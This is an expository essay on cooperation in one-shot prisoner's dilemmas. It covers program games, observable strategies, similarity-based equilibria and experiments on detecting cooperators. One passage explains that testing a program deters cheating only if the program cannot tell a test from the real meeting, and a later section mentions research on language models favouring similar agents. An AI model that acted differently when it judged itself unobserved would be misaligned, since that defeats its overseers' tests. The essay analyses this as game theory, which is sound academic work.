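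Suppose Bill tosses a coin. On heads he submits a program that always gives, and on tails he submits one that gives only to programs that give to the first. If Rose's program keeps against both, she gets 3 on heads and 1 on tails, averaging 2. If it gives to the first and keeps against the second, she gets 2 on heads and 3 on tails, averaging 2.5. So Rose can do better by giving to an unconditional cooperator if someone may be checking how she treats it. She still exploits the second program, so Bill would need a longer list in which each program checks how she treats the one before. Her best policy therefore depends on whether she thinks a strategist wrote the program she faces, and the program's text may not reveal that.

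### More players, and partners who randomise

Oesterheld's original program may never finish running when there are three players. If it usually runs both of the other programs, each of those usually runs two more, and the number of runs keeps multiplying. With ε at 0.1, the chance that the process ever finishes is at most one in nine, according to Cooper and colleagues' formula.

They solved this by having each program first draw a round number at random. A program in the first round moves immediately. A program in a later round runs all the others, but controls the random numbers they receive so that the simulated programs land in earlier rounds. The simulations therefore can't go deeper than the number drawn, and a program can look at the whole simulated history, not just the last move.

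If the programs share random numbers, they can sustain any pattern of play that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on them. These are nearly all the patterns that CliqueBot's method can sustain, and the programs' text does not have to match. If each program has only private random numbers, some of these patterns cannot be sustained.

Cooper and colleagues prove that in one three-player game, programs that interact only by running each other cannot sustain full cooperation without shared random numbers. In the game, three pirates have stolen 30 gold pieces. If they all cooperate, they get 10 each. A pirate who runs off with the gold alone gets 14, and the others get nothing. The other two can prevent this by both hiring lawyers, which leaves everyone with 9, but a single lawyer has no effect on a thief. Suppose the first pirate's program steals three quarters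 of the time, and each of the others independently detects theft three quarters of the time. Often only one of them hires a lawyer, and the thief averages 10.75. If they respond by stealing too, the thief still averages about 10.66. With shared random numbers, they would detect the theft at the same time and could both punish it.

Rose and Bill don't have this problem. In the caps game, giving always lowers the giver's payoff by a fixed amount and raises the other player's by a fixed amount, so each player's payoff is a sum of separate effects. Cooper and colleagues call such games additively separable, and show that private random numbers are enough for them. The result doesn't cover prisoner's dilemmas that aren't additively separable, such as the one with Axelrod's payoffs.

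Even with two players, one run may reveal too little if the partner randomises. In another of their examples, Rose has $3, which she can keep or send to Bill. If she sends it, the money doubles to $6, and he either returns $4 or keeps it all. Suppose she runs his program once and sends the money if the simulated Bill is fair. If he is always fair, he gets $2. If his program is greedy a quarter of the time, he averages $2.25, because it can be fair in her test and greedy in the real game. If she runs his program twice and sends the money only if it is fair both times, being greedy a quarter of the time earns him only about $1.69. She can test him twice because his program doesn't need to run hers.

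### Whether this is still the prisoner's dilemma

An orthodox game theorist can accept all of these results and still deny that anyone has cooperated in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. In that game, Rose chooses a move, and keeping is better whatever Bill does, whereas in the program game she chooses a program, and none is best against every program that Bill might submit. Oesterheld himself calls it an "alternative game", and Critch calls it a "meta-game". Duclaux and colleagues state that mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of the program game but not of the underlying prisoner's dilemma. Binmore made much the same complaint about Gauthier.

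The best reply is to concede this and say what hasn't changed. The payoffs are the same for every pair of moves. All four outcomes remain possible, whereas the argument from symmetry requires ruling out two of them. As Critch stresses, the players never meet again and have no reputation to protect. Tennenholtz adds that the programs still move simultaneously, and that the computer that runs them need not be the authority that carries out the moves.

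Tennenholtz's last point is weaker than it looks, because if Rose carries out the move herself, she can read "cooperate" on the screen and keep her cap anyway. The program Bill read would then not have settled what she would do, and she would be back in the original game. So the results require the computer, or some other arrangement, to bind each player to their program's output. If the players are bound in this way, Parfit's objection to Gauthier loses most of its force. Nobody has to argue that it is rational for Rose to hand over her cap after Bill has sent his, because she made her choice when she submitted the program, and at that point it was in her interest.

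Whether the program game matters then depends on how often people play something like it. Oesterheld says most game theorists find it a strange setting, because people can't read each other's source code. Even where programs compete, their owners may prefer secrecy. Trading firms have little to gain from showing rivals how their software works, since one firm's profit is largely another's loss. Auctioneers publish the rules of the auction, but bidders can keep their own bidding rules private. Oesterheld's more promising examples are a charity that publishes the code it uses to allocate donations, and governments bound by constitutions and public commitments. A constitution is much vaguer than a program, though, and officials can reinterpret it.

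In the program game, FairBot is a safer way to offer cooperation to a stranger than Oesterheld's program, or than tit for tat in a series of rounds. If Bill submits a program that always keeps, Rose gets 1 with FairBot, as much as she could get with any program. Oesterheld's program loses ε on average against him, and tit for tat would lose a point in the first round. But Bill could also submit a perverse program that gives only to programs that always keep. Rose would then get 3 by always keeping and at most 1 with FairBot.

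## How much of a partner must be visible in a single meeting

In the program game, each program can read every line of the other. People, firms and governments see far less of one another. In *Observable Strategies* (2009), the economist Karl Wärneryd argues that players can't see each other's strategies completely if every strategy is allowed, but he shows that they can cooperate while seeing much less.

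### Why complete visibility is impossible

Gauthier's players choose between only two dispositions, constrained and straightforward maximization, and Wärneryd asks why the others are missing. A player who can cooperate or defect with each of these two kinds of partner has four possible dispositions. Gauthier leaves out cooperating with both kinds and cooperating only with straightforward maximizers.

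Adding these two makes four kinds of partner, but Gauthier's dispositions cover only two. A complete rule needs a response to all four, and there are 16 such rules. If we count each of those rules as a kind of partner, there are 65,536 rules for responding to them, and the number grows again each time we repeat this step.

Wärneryd proves that no list of strategies can ever catch up, using an argument that goes back to the mathematician Georg Cantor:

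1. Suppose we had a complete list. Each strategy on it would give or keep against every strategy on the list, including itself.
2. Go through the list and note what each strategy does when it meets its own copy.
3. Define a new strategy that does the opposite. It keeps against strategies that give to their own copies, and gives to strategies that keep against their own copies.
4. The new strategy differs from each strategy on the list in at least one respect, which is how it treats that strategy.
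5. So the new strategy isn't on the list, and the list wasn't complete.

Applied to Gauthier's two dispositions, this recipe produces the perverse one that keeps against constrained maximizers and gives to straightforward ones.

The argument shows that anyone who claims transparent players can cooperate must first say which strategies are available, since an equilibrium depends on what each player could have done instead. It does not rule out cooperation between transparent players.

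Program games meet this demand by allowing only strategies that can be written as programs, which excludes most possible ways of responding to other programs. Someone could still try to write the strategy from step 3 as a program that runs its partner against a copy of the partner and then does the opposite. But when this program plays its own copy, the two run each other forever and neither makes a move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar problem in Danielson's work, where a program designed to match its partner could loop forever with one designed to do the opposite. Duclaux and colleagues avoid this by admitting only sets of programs that always finish when they play one another.

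Nigel Howard built games in levels. At the first level, Rose and Bill each choose a move. At the second, Bill chooses a response to each of Rose's moves, so he can always give, always keep, copy her or do the opposite. At the third, Rose chooses a response to each of those four strategies. From this level up, the game has an equilibrium in which both cooperate. In that equilibrium, Bill copies Rose, and Rose gives if Bill copies her and keeps against his other three strategies. But Rose has to see Bill's whole strategy while he sees only her move, and the theory doesn't specify who gets which role.

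### Seeing only the partner's group

Wärneryd's own solution treats the players alike. Each player can use any strategy but sees only which of two groups the other's strategy belongs to. A strategy therefore specifies whether to give or keep against each group, which makes four possible strategies. In one of his examples, group 1 contains the two strategies that give to group 1, and group 2 contains the two that keep against group 1.

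In the table, "give, keep" means giving to group 1 and keeping against group 2. Rose's payoff comes first.

| | Bill: give, give (group 1) | Bill: give, keep (group 1) | Bill: keep, give (group 2) | Bill: keep, keep (group 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rose: give, give (group 1) | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| Rose: give, keep (group 1) | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Rose: keep, give (group 2) | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
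| Rose: keep, keep (group 2) | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose Bill plays "give, keep", which makes him a conditional cooperator. Rose gets 2 from either strategy in group 1 and 1 from either strategy in group 2. To keep her cap when she meets him, she would have to move to group 2, and he would see that and keep his. So if both play "give, keep", they swap caps and neither can gain by changing strategy. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium.

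Rose can't tell whether Bill is a conditional cooperator or always gives, and she doesn't need to. Wärneryd concludes that a strategy needs information about what the partner plans to do against a cooperator, but doesn't have to recognise its own copies the way CliqueBot does.

This suggests repairing Gauthier's argument by treating his two dispositions as labels for groups rather than a full list of possible dispositions. People who give to constrained maximizers go in one group, whatever else they do, and everyone else goes in the other. If people can see only which group a partner is in, this also rules out Danielson's reciprocal cooperator, which keeps against unconditional givers and gives to conditional ones, because nobody can tell the two kinds of giver apart. But it doesn't protect unconditional givers from open defectors. Rose loses nothing by drifting from "give, keep" to "give,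 give" while Bill is a conditional cooperator, but once she has drifted, he can get 3 by keeping.

The method extends beyond the prisoner's dilemma. For any game with two players and finitely many moves, Wärneryd shows how to design groups that support payoffs as close as we like to any feasible pair that gives each player more than the other could hold them to. As in the folk theorem, these payoffs can be unequal.

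### When a partner can change its move unseen

Some ways of grouping strategies don't help. Suppose group 1 instead contains the two strategies that treat both groups alike, by always giving or always keeping, and group 2 contains the two that treat them differently. Rose still learns something true about Bill's disposition from his group, which narrows his possible strategies from four to two. But whatever Bill's strategy does when it meets hers, the other strategy in his group does the opposite, so he can switch from giving to keeping without her seeing any difference.

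In Duclaux and colleagues' version of the program game, a program receives a belief about its partner instead of the partner's text. The belief assigns a probability to each program the partner might be. They say a player has undetectable deviations if the player can replace their program with one that looks the same to the partner and makes whichever move the player likes. This must hold for every program the player might have submitted and every belief it might receive.

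The resulting theorem is that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of the pure equilibria of the program game are exactly those of the ordinary game. (In a pure equilibrium, neither player chooses a program at random.) For Rose and Bill, this means that both keep their caps. The proof is short:

1. Take any pure equilibrium, and look at the move that Bill's program makes in it.
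2. Find Rose's best reply to that move. In the caps game, it is always to keep.
3. Since Rose has undetectable deviations, she could submit a program that makes this best reply and looks to Bill's program just like her current one.
4. Bill's program would receive the same belief as before, so it would make the same move.
5. Rose would then get the most she can get against that move. But she can't gain by switching, because we started from an equilibrium, so her current program must already make a best reply.
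6. The same argument applies to Bill. Each move is a best reply to the other, so the two moves form an equilibrium of the ordinary game.

Conversely, mutual defection is still an equilibrium however much the programs reveal, just as it is when they can read each other's full text.

One player with undetectable deviations is enough to rule out cooperation in a pure equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma. If Rose can change her move without Bill's program detecting it, the first five steps show that she keeps in every pure equilibrium. Bill then gets 0 if his program gives, and he can always secure 1 by submitting a program that keeps, so he keeps too. This holds even if Rose can read every line of Bill's program.

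The theorem is also relevant to testing a partner whose code nobody can read. If Rose sees only how Bill's program behaves in a set of tests, she can't detect any change in what it does elsewhere. Duclaux and colleagues point out that testing, like simulated runs, can therefore deter cheating only if the program can't distinguish the real meeting from a test.

Imperfect tests can still deter cheating. Suppose Bill's program keeps whenever it classifies a meeting as real, and mistakes a test for the real meeting with probability g. Rose's program gives only if it never catches his program keeping in a test. With one test, Bill gets 1 if his program is caught and 3 otherwise, so he averages 3 − 2g. An honest program would earn him 2, so the test deters this form of cheating if g is at least 1/2. With several independent tests, a smaller g is enough, as long as it is above zero. If g is 0.2,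 three tests catch the program about 49 per cent of the time and four catch it about 59 per cent, so four are enough.

### How strong the signal has to be

Under partial transparency, the answer depends on the details. Duclaux and colleagues worked it out for eight programs, with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1 for T, R, P and S. A cooperator gives up 1 point and its partner gains 3, so these payoffs are slightly more favorable to cooperation than those in the caps game.

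Two of the programs always make the same move. Four run their partner against simple opponents, such as a constant defector, and respond to the result. The last two search for proofs. One is DupocBot, the practical version of FairBot. The other, DupocBot's mirror image, cooperates unless it can prove that its partner will defect.

The transparency level, t, is the average share of uncertainty about the partner's identity that a signal removes, if all eight programs are equally likely initially. At t = 0 the signal reveals nothing, and at t = 1 it identifies the partner exactly. The caution level, α, sets the probability threshold for cooperation. At α = 0.8, a program cooperates if it assigns a probability of at least 80 per cent to its partner being one it would cooperate with if it could identify it. This makes DupocBot exploitable, since it may cooperate with a partner it would defect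 against if it could identify it.

The researchers used two kinds of signal, each of which spreads probability over programs that resemble the actual partner. Under the behavioural signal, two programs are similar if they make the same moves against most of the eight programs. Under the syntactic signal, they are similar if a few edits would turn one's code into the other's. The table gives the lowest transparency at which an equilibrium with full cooperation exists.

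| Caution (α) | Behavioural signal | Syntactic signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The transparency thresholds for cooperation are sharp. With the behavioural signal and α = 0.8, defection is the programs' only equilibrium behaviour at t = 0.47, but full cooperation is an equilibrium at t = 0.48 and all higher levels. Programs that require certainty can cooperate only at full transparency.

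Mutual defection is also always an equilibrium, so the researchers also simulated populations in which programs that earn more than average become more common. At or above the threshold, every population ended in full cooperation. Below it, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges of the behavioural signal. In those ranges, populations cycled without settling, and both players cooperated in about a fifth of meetings.

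*The evolution of cooperation through imitation* reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which players tend to copy existing strategies and can identify an opponent's behaviour before they play. Perfect recognition leads to efficient outcomes in the long run. When recognition is imperfect, more accurate information leads to more efficient outcomes.

The exact thresholds are less certain than the general direction. They depend on which eight programs are playing, and Duclaux and colleagues tried other collections only at full transparency. They also depend on an assumption about DupocBot's meetings with two of the programs that run their partner. These two cooperate with DupocBot because it defects against a constant defector. To discover that they will cooperate, DupocBot must prove, within its length limit, that its own search for a proof that the defector cooperates would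 fail. Nobody knows whether a short enough proof exists.

The thresholds in the table assume that it doesn't. If it does, the programs can still reach full cooperation at high transparency, but there is no longer a single threshold. At the higher caution levels, cooperative equilibria also appear in some ranges of low transparency, followed by gaps with none.

### The same amount of information can help or not

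The two signals have different thresholds at almost every caution level, so the amount of information can't be all that matters. Wärneryd's four strategies are a simpler example. The table lists four ways to sort them into two groups, including the two already described. The middle column uses the same measure of transparency, assuming all four strategies are equally likely.

| Strategies in group 1 | Transparency | Can both players give in a pure equilibrium? |
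|---|---|---|
| Only the one that gives to group 1 and keeps against group 2 | 0.41 | Yes |
| The two that give to group 1 | 0.50 | Yes |
| The two that give to group 2 | 0.50 | No |
| The two that treat both groups alike | 0.50 | No |

The first grouping, another of Wärneryd's examples, reveals the least about a partner and still supports cooperation. The conditional cooperator is alone in its group, so it can recognise its copies.

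In the third grouping, Bill doesn't have undetectable deviations in the full sense, because everyone in group 1 gives to group 2 and he can't keep against group 2 without leaving group 1. But two members of group 1 can't sustain a swap, since either could keep against the other without changing groups. Nor can a member of each group, because the member of group 2 could keep without changing groups. Ruling out undetectable deviations is therefore necessary for cooperation but not sufficient, because a deviation must be visible at the point where a player would be tempted to make it.

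### Seeing only how similar the partner is

A signal can also support cooperation without describing the partner. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) studied pairs of agents that observe a single number measuring how differently they make the present decision.

In the simplest example, Rose and Bill each choose a threshold for an agent that will play for them. Each agent observes the gap between the two thresholds plus its own random error between 0 and 1, and gives if this total is no greater than its threshold. If both players choose a threshold of 1, the gap is zero and the error never exceeds 1, so both agents always give.

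Suppose Rose lowers her threshold to 0.9. The gap is now 0.1, so her agent gives 80 per cent of the time, when its error is at most 0.8, and Bill's gives 90 per cent of the time, when its error is at most 0.9. On average, she gains 0.2 points from keeping her cap more often and loses 0.2 points because Bill's agent gives less often. She can't gain by choosing any other threshold either, so the original thresholds are an equilibrium, though only just. If receiving a cap were worth 3 points to her instead of 2, lowering her threshold would leave her worse off.

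Larger errors needn't prevent cooperation, because the players can choose higher thresholds to match. Errors with no upper limit are more of a problem. If they are normally distributed, the agents in this example can't always cooperate in equilibrium. In the caps game, each agent gives at most half the time, and each player's expected payoff is at most 1.5.

Manipulation can also undermine cooperation. Suppose a player who submits a constant defector can make the other agent observe a difference of zero with probability m. The player gets 3 when this works and 1 when it doesn't, for an average of 1 + 2m. Full cooperation therefore isn't sustainable in the caps game if m is above 1/2.

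A signal with only two values can be enough. Suppose it is 0 if both players submit the agents they are supposed to, and 1 otherwise. If each agent punishes its partner when it observes a 1, the players can sustain any outcome that gives each at least what they could secure against punishment. These outcomes again include unequal bargains, such as one where Bill always gives and Rose gives two thirds of the time, which would earn him about 1.33 and her about 2.33.

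More natural measures of similarity rule out such bargains. Oesterheld and colleagues prove this for symmetric games in which each player's move has a separate effect on each payoff, as in the caps game. The proof requires that the measure treat both players alike, that no partner look more similar to an agent than the agent's own copy does, and that a large difference reveal little about the partner. Under these conditions, any Pareto-optimal equilibrium gives both players the same payoff. This is an advantage over full transparency, which leaves players many equilibria to choose from.

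Agents may still fail to find the cooperative equilibrium. The researchers trained pairs of neural networks on a more complicated prisoner's dilemma, in which each network repeatedly adjusted to do better against the other. Cooperation did not develop in any of the 26 runs that started from random networks. In another 28 runs, they first trained each network to do well against both its own copy and random opponents. Of these, 26 reached partial cooperation, and the average payoff was a little over halfway from mutual defection to full cooperation.

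*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) uses similarity differently. It develops a theory of similarity-based decisions to describe behaviour observed in large language models. An agent that considers changing its strategy takes this as evidence that similar agents will change theirs in the same way. Without similarity, the symmetric equilibria are the ordinary Nash equilibria, while exact copies must play the strategy that is best for them when they all play it. This is close to the evidential argument for cooperating with a replica, and Lewis would reject it for the same reason. He could accept the reasoning in the threshold game, because Rose's choice of threshold affects what Bill's agent observes.

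### What Rose has to see

Wärneryd's view is that Rose needs to know what Bill plans to do against a cooperator. Similarity doesn't reveal his plans directly, but it can help Rose infer them from what she knows about her own agent. If her agent gives to agents that decide as it does, and Bill's agent decides in nearly the same way, then his will probably give to hers.

This works only if the measure captures whether a program gives or keeps. Two programs could share ten thousand lines and differ in a single word that makes one give and the other keep. By most measures of code they would be almost identical, so Bill could swap one for the other with little risk that Rose would notice.

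Rose needs to see how Bill will treat a conditional cooperator in this meeting, and he must be unable to change that without changing what she sees. Bill needs to see the same about her. Neither has to know the other's payoffs, reasons or full decision procedure, or how the other would treat someone who always cooperates or always defects. Even a weak signal of how the other treats a conditional cooperator can be enough, though how weak it can be depends on the payoffs, the other strategies available and how cautious the players are.

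A supplier that will deal with a large firm only once may need to see just one page of its purchasing rules, if that page commits the firm to pay anyone who delivers and the firm's buyers have to follow it. The supplier doesn't need to read the firm's accounts or know what its managers are like. But if a buyer can quietly override the rules, reading the whole manual would give the supplier no reason to deliver first.

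## Whether dispositions can be read in practice, and whether they can be faked

Gauthier and Frank both rely on people being able to tell cooperators from cheats. Frank tested this with the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan in a study published in 1993.

### Predicting what a stranger will do

In one experiment, 99 strangers talked in groups of three for half an hour, knowing that everyone would then play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two. They could make non-binding promises to cooperate. The payoffs were $3, $2, $1 and $0, the same as in the caps game but in dollars. Each person also predicted what the other two would do, and the 198 predictions were right more often than chance would explain.

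The accuracy expected by chance depends on how common cooperation is. If nine players in ten cooperate, someone who always predicts cooperation will be right 90 per cent of the time without reading anybody. Researchers therefore often use an odds ratio. This is the odds that people predict cooperation when their partner cooperates, divided by the odds that they predict it when their partner defects. A ratio of 1 means they can't tell the two apart.

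Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, ran three similar experiments and pooled them with three earlier ones, including Frank's. The pooled odds ratio was 2.19, with a confidence interval from 1.34 to 3.57. So people can predict their partners' choices a little better than chance, even when those partners have a reason to mislead them. But the results varied a lot, and the three new experiments alone gave ratios of 0.90, 2.19 and 4.00. The experiment with the ratio of 0.90, which found no ability to predict, had the largest conversation groups, of up to four people. In the one with the highest ratio, players later learned each other's choices, so the game wasn't strictly one-shot. Leaving that experiment out lowers the pooled ratio to 1.99.

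These figures exclude people who announced that they would defect. Their partners believed them in every known case, so including them would make people look more perceptive.

Casual conversation seems to reveal less. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, had 105 students chat in groups of three for ten minutes. The students learned only afterwards that they could each keep $3 or give it to a partner, who would receive double. These are the caps payoffs multiplied by three. Two thirds of the choices were to give. Students correctly guessed whether a partner had given them the money in 109 of 206 cases, when 108 would be expected by chance.

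Other people watched the conversations on video. Those who knew that a game would follow guessed 213 of 411 choices correctly, against 207 expected by chance. Those who didn't know guessed 228 of 409 correctly, against 210 expected by chance, which is suggestive at best. The six people who guessed at each choice agreed with one another no more than chance would predict, so they can't all have been misled by the same sign.

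Cheats had no reason to put on an act during the small talk, which should have made them easier to spot, but nobody had a reason to look for cheats or ask for a promise either. Rose will usually know that she is about to make a deal with Bill, so the experiments in which people were told about the game before they talked are closer to her situation.

Dispositions are harder to read from photographs than in person. *Can We Detect Cooperators by Looking at Their Face?* reviews experiments that range from long personal meetings to passport-style pictures, and concludes that people can detect cooperators with small but significant accuracy under some of these conditions. *Accuracy in Facial Trustworthiness Impressions*, by Foo, Sutherland and colleagues, reports two meta-analyses, one on whether trustworthy-looking faces tend to belong to trustworthy people and one on whether judges do better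 than chance. Both found modest accuracy.

### Judging others by oneself

In the small-talk experiment, 87 per cent of the students' guesses about whether a partner had given or kept matched what they had done to that partner. The students guessed after making their own choices, so some may have adjusted their guesses to feel better about those choices. But *Experimental tests of the indirect evolutionary approach* describes a similar pattern in an experiment by Cain (1998). People who had kept at least 70 per cent of a sum they could share tended to predict that everybody would defect in a prisoner's dilemma. More generous people tended to expect cooperation from others who had been generous.

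This habit can help cooperators even if they can't read other people's dispositions. Orbell and Dawes (1993), in *Social Welfare, Cooperators' Advantage, and the Option of Not Playing the Game*, let people decline to play. Cooperators did better, relative to defectors, than when everyone had to play. This was because they were more willing to play and so met one another more often, not because they recognised and avoided defectors. Orbell later cited this work as evidence that people project their own intentions onto others.

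Suppose that either Rose or Bill can walk away from the swap, in which case each gets 1.5 points, halfway between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Half the people they might meet intend to cooperate, and the rest intend to defect. Cooperators agree to play 90 per cent of the time and defectors 10 per cent, because both expect others to be like themselves. Cooperators then average about 1.64 points per meeting and defectors about 1.57. If everyone had to play, cooperators would average 1 point and defectors 2.

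But projection can protect cooperators only from defectors who mistakenly think everybody cheats. A defector who realised that other people were more trusting, and always agreed to play, would average 2.15.

Defectors may even be more popular as partners than cooperators. In Myagkov and Orbell's *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, students played five games with unidentified partners and then picked partners by looking at them across a room, without talking. When students took turns picking, those who had never cooperated in the first five games were among the earlier picks 56 per cent of the time in one set of sessions and 62 per cent in another, compared with 19 and 21 per cent for those who had cooperated at least three times.

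Myagkov and Orbell suggest that defectors are better at looking trustworthy than others are at detecting the deception. They can't explain how defectors would do this while sitting silently with a clipboard. The finding is also based on only 27 strong cooperators across both sets, who might have been unpopular for some unrelated reason. Still, it doesn't support the idea that people can identify defectors by their faces.

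### Whether people read each other well enough

Conditional cooperation is worthwhile in the caps game only if Rose is more than twice as likely to trust a cooperator as to trust a cheat, and the required ratio rises as cooperators get rarer. This follows from the version of Gauthier's condition in which each player decides separately whether to trust the other.

Rose needs to be twice as likely to trust a cooperator as a cheat, and an odds ratio of 2.19 is too low for that in nearly every case. If she trusts half the cheats she meets, she trusts 69 per cent of cooperators, which is only 1.37 times the share. To be twice as likely to trust a cooperator, she would have to trust fewer than 8 per cent of cheats, and she would then turn away most cooperators too. The people in the experiments instead expected more cooperation than they got.

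However, the payoffs matter a great deal. In the table, everyone reads others' dispositions as accurately as the pooled ratio implies and gives whenever they trust the other player. The last two columns show how common conditional cooperators must be before their disposition is advantageous.

| Cheats trusted | Cooperators trusted | Share needed if a gift is worth twice its cost | Share needed if it is worth ten times its cost |
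|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 94% | 10% |
| 25% | 42% | No share is enough | 16% |
| 50% | 69% | No share is enough | 30% |
| 75% | 87% | No share is enough | 71% |

So the accuracy researchers have measured is too low for swapping caps, but could be enough for favours that take little effort and help a lot, such as giving a stranded driver a lift. Even at the top of the confidence interval, Rose would have to turn away about 70 per cent of cheats for conditional cooperation to be worthwhile in the caps game.

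The number of conditional cooperators is uncertain. Many experiments find that most people prefer to cooperate if their partner does. But *Experimental tests of the indirect evolutionary approach* describes an experiment in which 72 people played 12 rounds with changing partners. Afterwards, only 19 per cent ranked mutual cooperation above exploiting a cooperator, and another 17 per cent were indifferent. Some of the cooperation in single games may come from people who haven't yet learned what defection earns.

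### Green beards and secret handshakes

These experiments measure how well people read each other now. There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that any sign of a cooperative disposition could stay reliable. If the sign makes others cooperate, cheats gain by displaying it, and once enough of them do, it becomes a poor guide to who will cooperate.

Biologists call this the green-beard problem, after an example that Richard Dawkins made famous in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). In the example, a gene gives people green beards and makes them kind to anyone else with a green beard. The gene spreads because its carriers help one another, but a mutant that had the beard without the kindness would do even better.

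In the caps game, let x be the share of bearded people who give to other beards, and y the share of bearded people who always keep. Everyone else is clean-shaven and always keeps. On average they earn:

- Honest beard: 1 + x − y
- False beard: 1 + 2x
- No beard: 1

People with false beards always earn x + y more than people with honest ones. As false beards spread, y overtakes x, and people with honest beards then earn less than people with no beard. Once the honest beards have died out, everyone earns 1 and a beard no longer predicts cooperation.

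The economist Arthur Robson pointed out in 1990 that this process can also start cooperation. Suppose everyone defects except a few newcomers, who share a signal that nobody else uses or responds to. Robson called it a secret handshake. The newcomers give to anyone who makes the handshake and keep against everyone else. If they are 5 per cent of the population, they average 1.05 while the others get 1, so they spread. Universal defection can therefore be invaded. But the first impostor to make the handshake and then keep would average 1.10. In a prisoner's dilemma the cooperation is only temporary, though a new handshake could start it again.

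In a stag hunt, the handshake can bring about lasting cooperation, because an impostor who defects against a cooperator earns less than one who cooperates. Guilt can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt for the person who feels it, which makes Frank's account of guilt more attractive at first. But someone who lacks guilt and can pass for a person who has it is still in a prisoner's dilemma, and so earns more by defecting.

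The handshake resembles CliqueBot's test for a matching text, except that CliqueBot checks the other program's whole text, including the part that makes that program cooperate. A green beard or a handshake can stay the same while the behaviour that goes with it changes, so an impostor can display the signal and defect without being detected.

### Signals that are harder to fake

One reply is that a signal can last if sending it lowers a cheat's payoff more than a cooperator's. Suppose nearly everyone in the caps game is a conditional cooperator who loses 0.4 points by sending the signal and so nets 1.6. A cheat who sends it gets 3 points from a trusting partner, so the signal deters him only if he loses more than 1.4 points by sending it. Cooperators must lose less than 1 point, or they would do better to defect openly. A signal that takes the same number of points from everyone can't meet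 both conditions.

Finding a signal that continues to meet these conditions is harder than stating them. As Manson and colleagues note, any mutation that let defectors send the signal at as low a cost as cooperators do would spread. A costly signal therefore only delays faking unless something prevents such a mutation from appearing.

Frank answers that some signs of emotion are involuntary. The psychologist David DeSteno and his colleagues reported a possible example in 2012. People who crossed their arms, leaned back, and touched their hands or face more often while talking to a stranger later gave that stranger fewer tokens. In a second experiment, people expected fewer tokens from a humanoid robot when its operators made it perform these movements.

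Manson and colleagues counted the same four movements in their small-talk videos and found no link with defection. The robot experiment is also weaker evidence that dispositions can be read than it might seem, because people drew conclusions about trust from the movements of a machine that felt nothing. A body can therefore produce the cue without the emotion behind it.

Their students were also poor at spotting an important kind of cheat. Once the students' own choices were accounted for, they expected more cooperation from partners who scored higher on a questionnaire about callousness and manipulation. The researchers think such people may be charming.

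### Preferences that show some of the time

The economists Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya assumed in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007) that people act on whatever preferences they have, while evolution favours the preferences that earn the most in material terms. Someone might prefer a fair swap to two caps, even though two caps would do more for her survival. In their model, when two people meet, each sees the other's preferences with probability v.

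If v is 1, only efficient outcomes are stable. If v is 0, every stable outcome is a Nash equilibrium of the material game, which in the caps game means mutual defection. These results mostly hold when v is close to 1 or 0, except that an inefficient equilibrium may stop being stable as soon as there is any chance of seeing a partner's preferences.

The caps game shows how this could happen. Suppose everyone defects except a few newcomers, who prefer to give when they can see that their partner shares their preferences. The newcomers earn 1 against defectors, just as defectors do, but average 1 + v when they meet each other, so they do better than the defectors however small v is.

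Keeping cooperation going is harder. Suppose nearly everyone cooperates unless they can see that their partner is a defector. A defector entering this population does better than the cooperators unless v, the chance of being seen beforehand, is at least 1/2. The discount factor must reach the same threshold for grim trigger to sustain cooperation, because the chance of meeting again lowers a defector's expected payoff in the same way.

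These models allow for people reading each other's dispositions imperfectly, but not for people faking them. Rose sometimes sees nothing, but any cooperative preference she does see is real. A green beard is less reliable, because a defector who can grow one can pass as a cooperator. How reassuring the models are therefore depends on how easily people can fake real signs of character.

### What people's commitments suggest

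Experiments can also test whether people behave as though they had committed themselves to cooperating, without settling how they could do so. In a trust game, one player can send money to another, the experimenter increases the amount, and the second player decides how much to return. Second players often return something, though a selfish player would return nothing. The economist James Cox found that they return more when the first player chose to send the money than when the experimenter allocated them the same sum. This looks more like a response to being trusted than like general kindness.

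Promises can strengthen such commitments. In an experiment by Tore Ellingsen and Magnus Johannesson, one player chose whether to keep 60 kronor or invest them. If the player invested, the money grew to 100 kronor and a second player proposed how to divide it. If the first player rejected the proposal, neither received anything from the investment. When second players could make promises beforehand, more first players invested, and the second players tended to keep their word.

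Being known as someone who returns money can benefit a person even in a one-shot game with an unrelated stranger. Someone who only pretends to be committed to returning it would do better still, so a population of truly committed people isn't stable. But if people can sometimes recognise real commitment, a population without any isn't stable either. The likely result is that committed people and pretenders both persist, partners keep trying to tell them apart, and some trust survives despite the cheating.

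This seems to describe ordinary life better than either full transparency or a world where signals are worthless. It also fits the modest accuracy in the conversation experiments, since commitment is worth having as long as people spot it often enough. But the trust experiments show only that people have cooperative dispositions. Some of those dispositions may be habits from repeated dealings, and in a single meeting, a cooperative disposition that nobody can see only loses its owner money. Rose would probably learn more by asking Bill for a promise than by studying his face, since a promise may change what he does.

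### Language models that read each other's programs

In a program game, the program Bill displays is the one that will choose his move, so he can't display one disposition and act on another. But someone or something still has to read the program correctly, and Bill can write one that is hard to understand.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, 2025) tested how well twelve large language models read strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They gave the models the code of 239 strategies and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88 per cent of the time. When they removed the comments and replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, it was still right 84 per cent of the time. Strategies that made random choices were harder to classify.

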